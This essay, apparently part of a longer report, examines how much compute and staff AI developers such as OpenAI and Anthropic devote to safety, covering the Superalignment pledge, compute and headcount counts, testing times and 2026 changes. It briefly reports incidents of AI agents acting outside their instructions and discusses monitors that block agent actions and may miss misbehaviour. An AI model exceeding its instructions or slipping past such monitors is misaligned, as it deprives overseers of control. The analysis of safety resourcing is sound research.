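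NASA's budget lost about 13 percent of its purchasing power between 1993 and 2002, and the shuttle programme's budget lost about 40 percent over roughly the same period. The shuttle workforce, including contractors, shrank from about 30,000 people to about 17,500. NASA had also promised to launch a major section of the International Space Station by 19 February 2004. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that these pressures had left little margin for unexpected technical problems.

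Lack of money was only part of the explanation, because foam had been striking the shuttle since its first flights, long before the cuts of the 1990s. The board found that foam had come off on 65 of the 79 flights for which it had pictures. Every earlier flight with foam damage had landed safely, so managers gradually came to see the foam as a maintenance problem and, as at the refinery, underestimated a real danger after years without a disaster.

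While Columbia was in orbit, engineers who had seen film of foam striking the shuttle asked for pictures of the wing, but managers did not pursue their requests. The accident investigation board observed that the engineers had to prove the shuttle was unsafe, although NASA normally required proof that it was safe. The engineers needed the pictures to prove it was unsafe. A safety team that needs more compute to investigate a suspected hidden aim in a model could face the same difficulty if it has to demonstrate the aim before it gets the compute.

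The safety staff depended on the shuttle programme for their resources and could not carry out detailed analyses of their own. The board warned that cost and schedule could therefore influence their judgements without anybody intending it. Even a safety officer who isn't afraid of losing her job can be affected if she never gets the staff to study a question that programme managers consider settled.

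The board recommended that NASA create an independent technical authority to set the shuttle's technical requirements and decide on every exception to them. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for the programme's schedule or costs. The board also wanted the headquarters safety office to have independent resources and direct authority over the shuttle's safety staff. AI developers could similarly fund safety work from outside their product teams.

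Direct funding would have prevented the shuttle's managers from spending the authority's money on the next launch. Headquarters also had a budget ceiling, however, and could still have cut the authority's budget to pay for something else. The recommendation would have moved the decision about safety money up one level, to people with less at stake in any single launch. The board based it on expert judgement and did not compare programmes with and without separate funding for safety staff.

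### Why the damage comes late

At both BP and NASA, managers could cut spending for years before anything visibly went wrong. *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened*, by Nelson Repenning and John Sterman (2001), explains why managers find the damage from such cuts so hard to detect. It covers factories and product development, where the neglected work is maintenance, training and improving how people do their jobs.

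In their account, output depends on how many hours people spend producing and how much they produce per hour. They call the second quantity capability, meaning the organisation's capability rather than an AI model's. It builds up slowly through prevention and improvement and wears away slowly without them. Managers who want more output now can get it most quickly by taking hours from prevention.

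Suppose an employee spends 30 hours a week on production and 10 on prevention, and produces one unit per hour of production, or 30 units a week. Her manager then moves the 10 hours of prevention to production. Without prevention, her output per hour falls by 2 percent a week.

| | Weekly output with prevention | Weekly output without prevention |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 30 | 40 |
| After 13 weeks | 30 | 31 |
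| After 26 weeks | 30 | 24 |

Over the first quarter, she produces about 18 percent more than she would have with prevention, so a manager reviewed every three months would have a very successful first review. Weekly output drops below the old level around week 15, and the total loss exceeds the total gain after about week 31.

If the manager restores the 10 hours of prevention after half a year, weekly output immediately falls from 24 units to about 18, because the employee has fewer hours for production and hasn't yet regained her old productivity. Repenning and Sterman point out that improvement efforts usually worsen results before improving them, so managers under pressure abandon them early.

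When managers demand more and output rises at once, they also wrongly conclude that people had not been working hard enough. When output later falls, they demand more again, and staff comply by taking still more time from prevention. Repenning and Sterman base this account on case studies of companies' improvement programmes, including two at an American car maker, and on models of how such systems behave. They did not measure how common the pattern is.

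Neglect of safety work can be harder to notice than neglect of the prevention work in the example. Neglected maintenance eventually reduces output, so managers can at least see that something is wrong. If a developer moves 10 hours a week from the search for hidden aims to capability work, the output of its capability teams may never fall. The developer would then keep the initial gain from the extra hours, and might not notice a problem until there was an accident.

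Neglecting some kinds of safety work would eventually reduce output. A developer that stops maintaining its monitoring software will have more outages and false alarms, and its engineers will spend more time on emergencies. Repenning and Sterman's account applies almost unchanged to this kind of work, and managers have a reasonable chance of noticing the decline in output.

### Rising revenue and scarce chips

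Most of the studies so far suggest that a company with more money should be safer. The best evidence on what happens when business is good comes from metal mines. *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety* (Charles, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) studied how short-term changes in world commodity prices affected injuries in American mines. A mine can't control those prices, so the changes come close to a natural experiment.

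A higher metal price gives a mine more cash, which could pay for safer equipment, but it also increases the sales lost for each hour that miners spend on training or repairs. Charles and colleagues found that higher prices substantially increased both injuries and violations of safety rules. Injuries fell when a change gave mines more cash without making production more profitable, so a shortage of cash did harm safety, though less than the incentive to produce did.

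The mining and nuclear results seem to conflict, because production became more rewarding in both industries. At a nuclear plant, unsafe events are a major cause of lost output, so an owner who wants more output has to prevent them. In a mine, preventing an injury often means stopping work that would otherwise continue. Which case applies to an AI developer depends on whether its safety work mostly keeps the product running or mostly delays it. Safety testing before a release is largely like preventing injuries in a mine, since each week of testing postpones sales.

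AI developers in 2026 also resemble the booming mine more than the indebted companies Cohn and Wardlaw studied. Anthropic had plenty of cash and fast-growing revenue. The supply of chips set its ceiling, and a rival's next model gave it a strong reason to use them for capability work. As in the earlier example of a developer with 100 units of compute, a company can allocate less to safety because capability work has become more valuable, even as the company gets richer.

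Fast growth may also create risks that resemble the effects of a tight budget. Cohn and Wardlaw note that a growing company can have more injuries because its employees are new or overworked. A developer that doubles its staff in a year could overlook a problem in a model for the same reasons, whatever share of its compute goes to safety.

More money would help a developer's safety teams where money is the main limit, for example in hiring, but would help much less where the limit is chips or testing time.

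## OpenAI's 20 percent pledge: a case inside one company

The accident studies cover companies under pressure but not how their managers set safety budgets. At least a partial account exists for one AI developer, OpenAI, which publicly promised a large amount of compute to safety research in July 2023. People who worked on that research later described what they received.

### The promise

OpenAI made the promise in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), a blog post of 5 July announcing a new team led by Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. Alignment means getting AI systems to do what people intend. The Superalignment team had four years to solve the main technical problems of doing this with systems much smarter than people. Leike explained that month in AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023) that the team planned to train an AI system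 about as good at alignment research as a person, and then have it work on the problem.

OpenAI worded the promise in two ways. Near the top of the post, it said it was starting the team and dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". Further down, it said it would use the 20 percent over the next four years for "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment", and that it expected many teams to contribute. The compute seems to be for the new team under the first wording, and for research on the problem by any team under the second. Neither wording seems to cover safety in general, because OpenAI described the team's work as an addition to its existing work on the safety of current models such as ChatGPT.

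Both wordings limit the promise to compute that OpenAI had secured by July 2023, but some coverage omitted that limit. The South China Morning Post described the promise as a fifth of the compute OpenAI "has secured over the next four years", which could include later purchases. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that interviewed Leike, told listeners that the project would get over 20 percent of OpenAI's computational resources. Listeners could reasonably have expected the project to get a fifth of whatever compute OpenAI owned in 2027.

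### Refused requests

The team lasted ten months. Sutskever left OpenAI in mid-May 2024, and Leike announced his resignation the same week. In a statement reported by Fortune (2024), Leike said that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He was more restrained about compute, saying that his team had sometimes struggled to get it in recent months and that its research had become harder.

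A few days later, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) gave a more detailed account from half a dozen people familiar with the team's work. They said that the team's compute came out of the company's regular budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter, and never came close to 20 percent of what the company had secured by July 2023. Researchers could also request "flex" compute, extra processors for projects that came up between the quarterly budgets, but the sources said OpenAI's leaders routinely refused the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice-president of research, passed on these decisions, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those who made them. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment.

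The team still published research, including a paper in December 2023 on using a weaker AI model to control a stronger one. But one source told Kahn that the shortage of compute had delayed the team's more ambitious ideas.

Four people who had worked on the team or closely with it told The New Yorker that it had received between 1 and 2 percent of the company's compute, according to extracts from the magazine's April 2026 article quoted by the commentator thezvi in *OpenAI #16*. A researcher on the team said that most of this was on OpenAI's oldest cluster, with the worst chips. The researchers believed OpenAI was keeping better chips for work that made money, which OpenAI disputes. When Leike complained to Murati, she reportedly told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic.

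The two reports agree, but they may not be independent, since some of the same people could have been sources for both. The sources who described the shortage were also close to the team, and no one who set the budget has given a public account of it. The people who spoke to Kahn had something to lose, because OpenAI's exit agreements at the time allowed it to take back the equity of former employees who criticised it, although Altman said it had never done so. That risk makes a careless accusation less likely, but people can honestly misremember a percentage or disagree about what it is a percentage of.

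### OpenAI's replies

In reply to Leike, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that the company had a lot more to do. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, then wrote a longer reply claiming that the company was willing to delay releases over safety concerns, according to the Axios article *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024). Neither reply, as reported, gave a figure for the team's compute.

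OpenAI presented the end of the team as a reorganisation. In Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Dissolves Key Safety Team After Chief Scientist's Exit* (2024), the company says it was integrating the group more deeply across its research. It told Axios that this had begun weeks earlier, so the change may not have been only a response to the resignations. Google and Meta had also spread safety staff among other teams, and all three companies argued that safety work benefits from being done throughout the company. Critics told Axios that a dedicated team is better at securing resources. A dedicated team also makes a shortage easier to see, because once the researchers work in several teams, their compute is part of those teams' budgets and an outsider can no longer ask what the safety team received.

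In July 2024, five US senators wrote to Altman to ask whether OpenAI would honour its commitment to dedicate 20 percent of its computing resources to AI safety research (Office of Senator Brian Schatz, 2024). If so, they wanted to know how, and if not, what percentage safety research was actually getting. They did not mention that the pledge covered only computing resources secured by July 2023, or that it was specifically for superintelligence alignment.

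Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that the company would continue to uphold the promise, BNN Bloomberg (2024) reported. In his letter, he described it as a commitment to dedicate at least 20 percent of the compute OpenAI "had secured" to AI safety over a multi-year period. He added that the commitment was "always intended to apply to safety efforts happening across our company", not to one team. He did not say in the passage how much compute OpenAI had used for these efforts so far.

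The original post supports the part of that reply about many teams contributing, but not the widening of the purpose from superintelligence alignment to AI safety. The wider purpose is much easier to satisfy because it includes work that OpenAI would do a lot of without any promise, such as training ChatGPT to decline harmful requests. The category may have widened further. According to Tech Brew, Altman told The New Yorker that OpenAI would still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects".

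### How much compute 20 percent was

OpenAI promised a fixed amount of compute while its total compute was growing very fast. Suppose the compute it had secured by July 2023 was 100 units a year. A fifth of that is 20 units, or 5 units a year if spread evenly over four years. If the company's yearly capacity then triples each year, 5 units is 5 percent of the total in the first year and 0.2 percent in the fourth.

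The tripling is only an illustration, but it is close to OpenAI's own figures. *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (Friar, 2026), by OpenAI's chief financial officer, lists the company's capacity as 0.2 gigawatts in 2023, 0.6 in 2024 and about 1.9 in 2025. Newer chips generally do more computing per watt, so processing capacity probably grew even faster.

OpenAI never told the team how it would calculate the 20 percent, according to one of Kahn's sources. This person said it could have meant 20 percent a year, 5 percent a year, or 1 to 2 percent a year for three years with most of the compute in the fourth year. The table shows these three possibilities and the version in much of the coverage, a fifth of all the compute OpenAI has.

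| Meaning of the promise | Total over four years | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth of all compute in each year | 800 units | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| A fifth of the 2023 capacity in every year | 80 units | 20% | 6.7% | 2.2% | 0.7% |
| 20 units, spread evenly | 20 units | 5% | 1.7% | 0.6% | 0.2% |
| 20 units, with 17 of them in the last year | 20 units | 1% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% |

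The most generous interpretation would give safety 40 times as much compute as the least generous. "Secured" is also unclear. It might include chips that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received, which would make the base larger than 100 units.

How far the reported 1 to 2 percent fell short depends on what the pledge meant. Measured against 20 percent, it is a tenth or less of what OpenAI promised. The gap is smaller if the promise was 20 units spread evenly. The table keeps capacity constant within each year, but if capacity tripled smoothly over each year, 5 units a year would have fallen from 5 percent of the company's compute in July 2023 to about 2 percent by May 2024, averaging about 3 percent. The team would then have received between a third and two thirds of what it was promised for that period. If OpenAI always meant to provide most of the compute in the last year, 1 to 2 percent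 in the first year was on schedule.

A late schedule makes some sense, because the team's plan needed the most compute once it had an automated researcher to run. But the team asked for more compute in its first year, and OpenAI's leaders refused. Nobody can check whether the company has kept to a late schedule until the end, when different managers may be in charge.

The age of the chips is a separate problem. OpenAI could provide the compute it had secured by July 2023 with the chips it had then, so giving the team an old cluster did not clearly break the promise, but it could make the team's share worth much less. If other teams' chips did three times as much work per hour, 1.5 percent of the company's chip-hours on old chips would be only about 0.5 percent of its processing. It is unclear from the quoted extracts whether the four people were estimating chip-hours or processing.

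The four years end in July 2027, so OpenAI can still keep the promise in its narrowest sense. In the illustration, all 20 units equal 0.7 percent of the fourth year's compute, or less than three days' use of all the company's chips. OpenAI's shift of compute to safety in 2026, which the next section describes, might be several times that amount, if it counts toward the pledge.

### Why the team ran short

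Leike's remark about shiny products suggests that product work crowded out the team's research. If it did, refusals should have been most common before launches, when OpenAI needed chips to finish a new model and serve it to customers, but the dates of the refusals are not public.

Later reporting shows that OpenAI also refused compute to teams outside safety. *OpenAI's ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (Irish Times, 2026) draws on ten current and former employees, who said that OpenAI had moved resources from experimental work to the language models behind ChatGPT. Researchers on other projects were often denied compute or given too little to validate their ideas. Staff on Sora and DALL-E, which generate video and images, also felt short of resources, although both were products. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, rejected this account and said that long-term, foundational research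 still received most of the company's compute and investment.

This evidence dates from about two years after OpenAI refused the Superalignment team's requests, and the company's priorities could have changed in between. But if the same pressures existed in 2023, OpenAI may have refused the requests because the team's work was far from the main language models, not because it was safety work. Safety work would still have been crowded out, but by capability work on those models as much as by products.

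OpenAI's leaders may also have doubted the research itself. They seem to have refused a senior capability researcher's request for this reason. Jerry Tworek, who led the company's work on reasoning models, wanted more compute and staff to study how a model can keep learning from new data. People close to him told The Irish Times that the leadership rejected his appeals. People familiar with the dispute said Jakub Pachocki, by then chief scientist, disagreed with his scientific approach.

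There are some signs of similar doubts about the Superalignment team. Kahn writes that Altman and Brockman's reply to Leike emphasized testing models under development much more than theories about how to make future models safe. The Decoder raised the possibility that people had expected very capable AI too soon, and so had overestimated how urgent the team's research was. But it also noted that John Schulman, the co-founder who took over the work, thought human-level AI was possible within two or three years.

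A preference for testing current models over studying future ones is roughly what the second claim about shared ceilings predicts, because tests on existing models produce results sooner. A manager who sincerely thought experiments were better science would make the same choice. Outsiders would find it hard to tell which explanation is right, especially when a team, like the Columbia engineers, lacks the means to prove its case.

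If managers refused the team's requests mainly because they doubted its work, we would expect them to have funded other safety projects they found more convincing, and to have approved at least the team's strongest requests. Kahn's sources describe refusals as routine, which counts a little against this explanation. But none of the requests are public, so outsiders can't judge how good they were.

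The conflict of November 2023 probably made the team's problems worse. Sutskever, who was then on OpenAI's board, voted to fire Altman. Staff directed most of their anger at the board, Altman returned, and Sutskever lost his board seat and never came back to work. Kahn's sources said Sutskever was the only person on the team with enough influence to win arguments over its compute. Five sources said the team's problems worsened after the conflict, while another said they had existed from the start.

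Both accounts can be true. The conflict could explain a further drop, but not why the team was already far below 20 percent before it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher, similarly said that his concerns about the company's culture began before the conflict, but that there was no turning back after it (Goldman, 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*). The team's quarterly allocations would show how much the conflict mattered. It would be a major cause if the team's share fell from 4 percent to 1 percent that winter, and a minor one if the share held steady at 1.5 percent.

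A simpler possibility is that nobody turned the promise into a budget. No executive is publicly known to have been responsible for delivering the compute, the team didn't know how to count it, and OpenAI reviewed the team's share every quarter, as it did every other team's. Murati's reported remark suggests that at least one of the people deciding on requests did not consider the promise binding. Leike told The New Yorker that the plan had been "a pretty effective retention tool", and an announcement can help keep staff even if the company doesn't deliver the compute.

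The missing budget explains how OpenAI could fall short without anyone deciding to break the promise, but one of the other explanations is still needed to show why the chips went to other uses each quarter. The most plausible account is a combination in which the promise gave the team no claim that managers had to respect, the chips went to more valued work on the main models, and the team then lost the one leader who could argue for it.

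If that is right, the team never had a protected allocation, so its experience can't show whether one would have worked. The case only partly supports the first claim. Safety researchers who shared a ceiling with capability work asked for more compute and didn't get it, but there is no similar period or team with protected compute for comparison.

Records of capability teams' flex requests from the same months would be the most useful missing evidence. If OpenAI's leaders refused, say, 70 percent of requests from both the Superalignment team and capability teams, the cause was probably a general shortage of chips. If they refused 70 percent of the Superalignment team's requests but only 20 percent of the capability teams', they either valued the Superalignment team's work less or had something against the team. The comparison would have to allow for the size of the requests and for what each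 team already had, because a team with a large quarterly budget can have every flex request refused and still do its work.

The total compute for all of OpenAI's safety work is also missing. If other safety teams gained the compute that the Superalignment team was refused, capability work had not crowded out safety work as a whole, and the dispute was about which kind of safety research to fund.

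## What staff counts, compute figures and testing times show at AI developers

The quarterly allocations that could settle the dispute over OpenAI's Superalignment team are not public. Other evidence on safety's share of resources appeared in 2025 and 2026, when Anthropic released compute figures for a single week, outsiders counted safety staff and publications at several developers, and journalists reported how long OpenAI's testers had with new models. Each measure is biased, and the direction of the bias is often easier to work out than its size.

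### One week of compute

About 6 percent of the compute that Anthropic used for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July 2026 went to safety work, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. The estimate comes from Anthropic's September post, *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) reported that the safety work included alignment, evaluations and interpretability, the study of how a model works internally.

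The 6 percent is safety's share of Anthropic's research compute. Serving paying customers and free users accounted for about a third of the company's compute spending in the first half of 2026, so safety's share of the total was probably about 4 percent. Anthropic spent roughly $5.9 billion on compute for research and internal use in those six months. If the July week was typical, about $360 million of that, or 6 percent, went to safety.

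Anthropic reportedly counted work that served safety and capability equally as capability work. If so, 6 percent is near the low end of what an honest count could give. A figure from a single week can also be too high or too low. Suppose that safety teams use 5 percent of research compute in most weeks but 15 percent in one week each quarter, when they retrain a model many times to study an unwanted behavior. Their average is just under 6 percent, but a count from any one week would give 5 or 15 percent.

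Anthropic cautions that safety research usually needs less compute than training the largest models, Infobae reports, so safety may account for a much larger share of its researchers than of its compute. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the company had "always devoted a substantial fraction" of its efforts to AI risks. The compute figure is consistent with his claim, since those efforts include staff time and policy work, but doesn't support it.

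Anthropic also published a figure of 12 percent, and news reports disagree about what it measures. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* describes it as the share of research compute that went to research carried out by AI agents. Mint, Infobae and the Israeli newspaper Globes describe it as safety's share of the compute used for that research. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reports that 6 to 12 percent of computing resources went to safety, depending on the type of research. That range makes sense only if both numbers are safety shares, so Mint, Infobae and Globes are probably right.

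On that reading, safety's share of the agents' research is twice its share of research overall. If the agents' research used a quarter of all research compute, safety would get only 4 percent of the rest. One possible reason is that agents mostly write code and read transcripts, which safety teams need a lot of, while other research includes large training runs.

### Whether monitoring counts

OpenAI said in August that its new safety monitoring added about 20 percent to compute use (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). If that means 20 extra units for every 100 units of monitored work, monitoring takes about 17 percent of the resulting 120 units. This is nearly three times the share that Anthropic reported for safety work, so any comparison between the two companies depends heavily on whether both count monitoring as safety work.

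Anthropic also monitors its agents. Mint reports that about 30,000 were working at any one time in August on the company's most-used internal platform, and that a monitor checked each action before the agent took it. The monitor blocked about one decision in 47,000. A separate system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review and passed about 50 of the most urgent cases to people.

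Monitoring is easy to defend in a budget meeting because it produces new numbers every week, but those numbers measure activity more than safety. A block rate of one in 47,000 could mean that the agents almost never misbehave, or that the monitor misses most of their misbehavior. Either way, spending more on monitoring gives a developer more activity to report, which isn't true of spending more on looking for hidden aims.

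Nobody outside Anthropic is publicly known to have checked the July figures. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) proposes that auditors check such claims by confirming that the chips they can see are doing the work the company describes, and that the company has no chips they can't see. The second check matters because a company could report accurately on one data centre while doing capability work in another.

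Anthropic says it will let outside evaluators monitor measures like these from inside the company. thezvi says in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that evaluators have not yet received the full employee-like access the developers promised, partly because the developers want to protect their intellectual property.

The bias in compute figures could change if the figures start to have consequences. A company that volunteers a figure can apply a strict rule for what counts as safety, but one with a legal limit on its capability compute would have a reason to label as much work as possible as safety. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) therefore propose a definition for such limits that counts doubtful cases as capability work.

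### Counting safety staff

In March 2026, the London business intelligence firm Glass.ai counted safety staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI for a Bloomberg Opinion column. The developers had declined to give the columnist any figures. Glass.ai identified 373 people working on safety out of more than 11,000 employees, or at most about 3.4 percent. Anthropic had 119 of the 373.

Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles. This method misses people whose public profiles don't mention safety, and the column says the search probably missed some at every company. To compensate, Glass.ai also looked among people with vague titles such as "member of technical staff", and it included fellows on temporary contracts and participants in bug bounty schemes, which pay people for reporting flaws. The column describes all 373 as working full time on safety, which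 seems unlikely for the bug bounty participants.

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all said the estimates were too low, but they again declined to provide their own. Anthropic said its key teams all do safety work and that 119 "materially understates" how many of its employees spend their days reducing AI risks. Anthropic may well be right, but outsiders can't check without the numbers it keeps private.

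Such errors could change the result considerably. If Glass.ai found only one safety worker in three, the true share was about 10 percent. The total of 11,000 presumably includes salespeople, lawyers and other staff who do neither safety nor capability work. If half the employees are technical, the same 373 people are 6.8 percent of technical staff. The count is good evidence that safety staff were a small minority in early 2026, but it is too imprecise to show whether their share was 4 percent or 10 percent.

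Headcount can also be a poor measure of what a team achieves. The column notes that about a dozen of DeepMind's roughly 4,000 employees did most of the protein-folding work that earned its chief executive a Nobel Prize. One person wrote most of the 84-page document that sets out how Anthropic's models should behave. The columnist uses these examples to show how little the companies invest in work that benefits the public.

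Headcounts don't show what else a team has to work with. Researchers at OpenAI have to apply to top executives for computing credits, according to The Irish Times, so an extra researcher without credits may add very little. AI agents also now do much of the work. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents' hours in interactive sessions outnumbered employees' hours by 6 to 1 at the company in August 2026. OpenAI reported 3.1 agent workdays for every human one, according to *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* (Constantin, 2026).

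Suppose a company has 100 employees, 4 of them in safety, and its AI agents work 6 hours for each employee's hour. Safety makes up 4 percent of the staff, but its share of all hours worked depends on how the company uses the agents. That share is about 11 percent if 12 percent of the agents' hours go to safety, and about 2 percent if only 2 percent do.

However, headcount still matters when teams use agents. Wilmers and colleagues found that human attention had become the bottleneck, and that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Safety teams could therefore have plenty of agents but too few people to judge the agents' findings. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) recommends that companies track how researchers divide their time, which would be much more useful for this purpose than job titles.

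### Safety's share of published research

Anyone can count a company's publications without its help. Finke (2026), in *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index. An AI model estimated from each title how likely the work was to be about safety, and Finke fitted a trend for each company. Safety's share of publications rose at OpenAI and slightly at DeepMind, but fell steadily at Anthropic.

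This result is surprising for the company with the strongest reputation for safety, and it may be partly an error. A reader of Finke's forum version pointed out that the study left out Anthropic's separate alignment blog, the only place many of its safety posts appear. Finke agreed that a second version should include it. Finke also acknowledges that Anthropic could have kept its safety research steady while announcing more of its other work. The uncertainty ranges for the three companies overlap or nearly do, so the study doesn't support ranking them.

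Another reader objected that developers rarely publish research that makes their best models more capable. This is a more serious problem, because publications will then overstate safety's share of research by an unknown amount. Suppose a company completes 100 capability projects and 10 safety projects in a year. If it publishes 10 of the capability projects and 8 of the safety projects, safety makes up 44 percent of its publications but only 9 percent of its projects. If it completes the same mix of projects the next year but publishes only 4 of the capability projects, safety's share of publications rises to 67 percent.

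DeepMind's figures have the opposite bias because it publishes a lot of scientific research that has little to do with its main language models, which lowers safety's share of the total. Finke also reports hearing from safety researchers at DeepMind that they find it harder to get resources or permission to publish. This account is secondhand and comes only from people Finke knows, but it suggests that a company's publishing rules can affect safety papers too.

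Publications are more useful for comparing kinds of safety research, because companies' willingness to publish varies less between them. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) sorted by type 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Because some research may stay unpublished, they also considered how strong an incentive the companies had to do each kind.

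They identified three neglected areas in which they did not expect companies' incentives to improve much. The first is model organisms of misalignment, which are models that researchers deliberately train to behave badly to study how the behaviour arises. The second is multi-agent safety, the study of dangers that arise when many AI systems interact. The third is safety by design, which means building AI systems in ways that allow strong guarantees about their behaviour.

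This pattern only partly fits the claim that companies favor safety work that is easy to measure. Safety by design fits well, because it might take many years to produce anything a company could use. Multi-agent safety also fits, but for a different reason, since a company may gain little from preventing harm that involves other companies' systems. Experiments with model organisms don't fit, because they give fairly concrete results. Neither does interpretability, because the companies published a good deal of it even though its contribution to safety is hard to put into numbers. Commercial usefulness seems to explain the pattern at least as well as ease of measurement.

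### Days instead of months

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days to test its latest models for dangerous abilities, down from several months. People familiar with the tests said that OpenAI had spent about six months evaluating GPT-4 before releasing it in 2023. Some testers had less than a week for a new model due out in April 2025. OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them.

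Both accounts can be accurate. Automated tests, such as those measuring refusal rates, take hours, so they can still be run when the schedule is cut from three months to one week. An expert who needs three weeks to learn how a model behaves before finding anything unusual can't do that work in one. Shorter schedules therefore shift testing towards what can be scored automatically, even if nobody intends that. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing.

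The anecdote doesn't show that shorter tests miss more today, because automated tests and testers' methods have improved since 2023. A developer could check by having a second group keep testing for three months after the first group finishes, and comparing what each found. Releases have also become more frequent. A company that updates its model four times a year and tests each update for three weeks does as much testing as one that tests a single release for twelve weeks, and small updates may need less testing.

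However, a fixed testing period becomes less adequate as progress speeds up. In 2026, Anthropic let METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, review its internal data and interview its staff. METR estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). If Anthropic kept the same release schedule and testing period, its testers would have roughly twice as much new ability to examine.

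In November 2026, Anthropic took two steps that could give testers more time. It paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). It also said it would try a 14-day wait after training each model that goes beyond existing abilities. According to Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, staff may not use the model for capability research during the wait. They may use it for safety and security work once the company clears it for internal use.

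Anthropic's two-week wait is longer than the time some testers in the Financial Times report had. But the wait restricts how Anthropic uses a model internally and doesn't guarantee anyone two weeks of testing. If clearing a model for internal use takes ten days, safety staff will have four days with it before capability teams can use it too.

### People and chips moved in 2026

In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both said they had moved resources to safety or slowed capability work.

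| When announced | Company | Change |
|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Paused some training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold |
| August | Anthropic | Moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy |
| September | OpenAI | Moved 5 to 10 percent of its compute to safety |
| November | Anthropic | Had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security, and was moving more than 100 others |
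| November | Anthropic | Delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January |

Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, gave the company's compute figure to MIT Technology Review. If he meant 5 to 10 percent of all OpenAI's compute, the shift alone is several times the 1 to 2 percent that the Superalignment team reportedly received. Its significance depends on safety's previous share, since an extra 5 points would double a share of 5 percent but increase a share of 20 percent by only a quarter.

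The meaning of the figure also depends on what OpenAI counts. Suppose it applies the new monitoring to half of its compute, and the monitoring adds 20 percent to the work it covers. Monitoring would then take about 8 percent of all compute, which falls within Chen's range. The entire shift could therefore be monitoring, with no extra chips for research on hidden aims. No public evidence shows that it is, but the figure is equally consistent with a large increase in safety research and with no increase.

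Anthropic's staff moves are easier to interpret because the company named the teams that people left. Mathur reports that the dozens of technical employees who moved to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards came mainly from reinforcement learning, pre-training and inference. Pre-training is the first and longest stage of building a model, and reinforcement learning is a later stage that rewards the model for good results. Most had therefore been doing capability work or serving customers. The further 100 or more include some of the company's senior technical leaders.

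These two groups more than doubled Anthropic's safety staff if Glass.ai's count of 119 was right. Even if the true number was 400, an extra 150 people would be an increase of more than a third. The 150 product engineers who moved in August are harder to classify, because security is safety work, but any company with millions of customers would need to do much of the work on reliability and privacy.

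When a developer moves staff from capability work to safety work, it doesn't necessarily move compute with them. Suppose 100 safety researchers share 6 units of compute. If 150 colleagues join them from capability teams and the allocation stays the same, each safety researcher's share falls by 60 percent, while the remaining capability researchers have more compute each. Engineers from pre-training also need time to learn a new field. Safety output could therefore grow more slowly than safety staff for some months.

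Amodei called Anthropic's six-week training delay substantial because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, ABC News reports, and he said the company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January. But capability researchers can keep developing better methods during the delay. Lifland warns that delaying training runs without slowing this research builds up unused progress, which could then arrive suddenly when training resumes. A six-week delay to one training run might therefore reduce capability work by much less than six weeks.

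### Better information or a late correction

These changes show that a company can raise safety's share quickly without a protected allocation. This is evidence against the strongest version of the first claim, that a shared ceiling always keeps safety low. The changes do not show whether the earlier shares were too low.

The changes at OpenAI and Anthropic followed a wave of incidents in which AI agents acted outside their instructions. According to Fortune (2026), the incidents led more than 1,100 employees of four developers to sign an open letter asking the US government to help create a way to slow AI development if necessary. Amodei said no incident had prompted the November decision. He had written in September that the speed of recent progress had convinced him that investing in risk prevention alone was no longer enough. Managers who learn that models have become more dangerous should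 spend more on safety, but their earlier budgets may have been reasonable given what they knew then.

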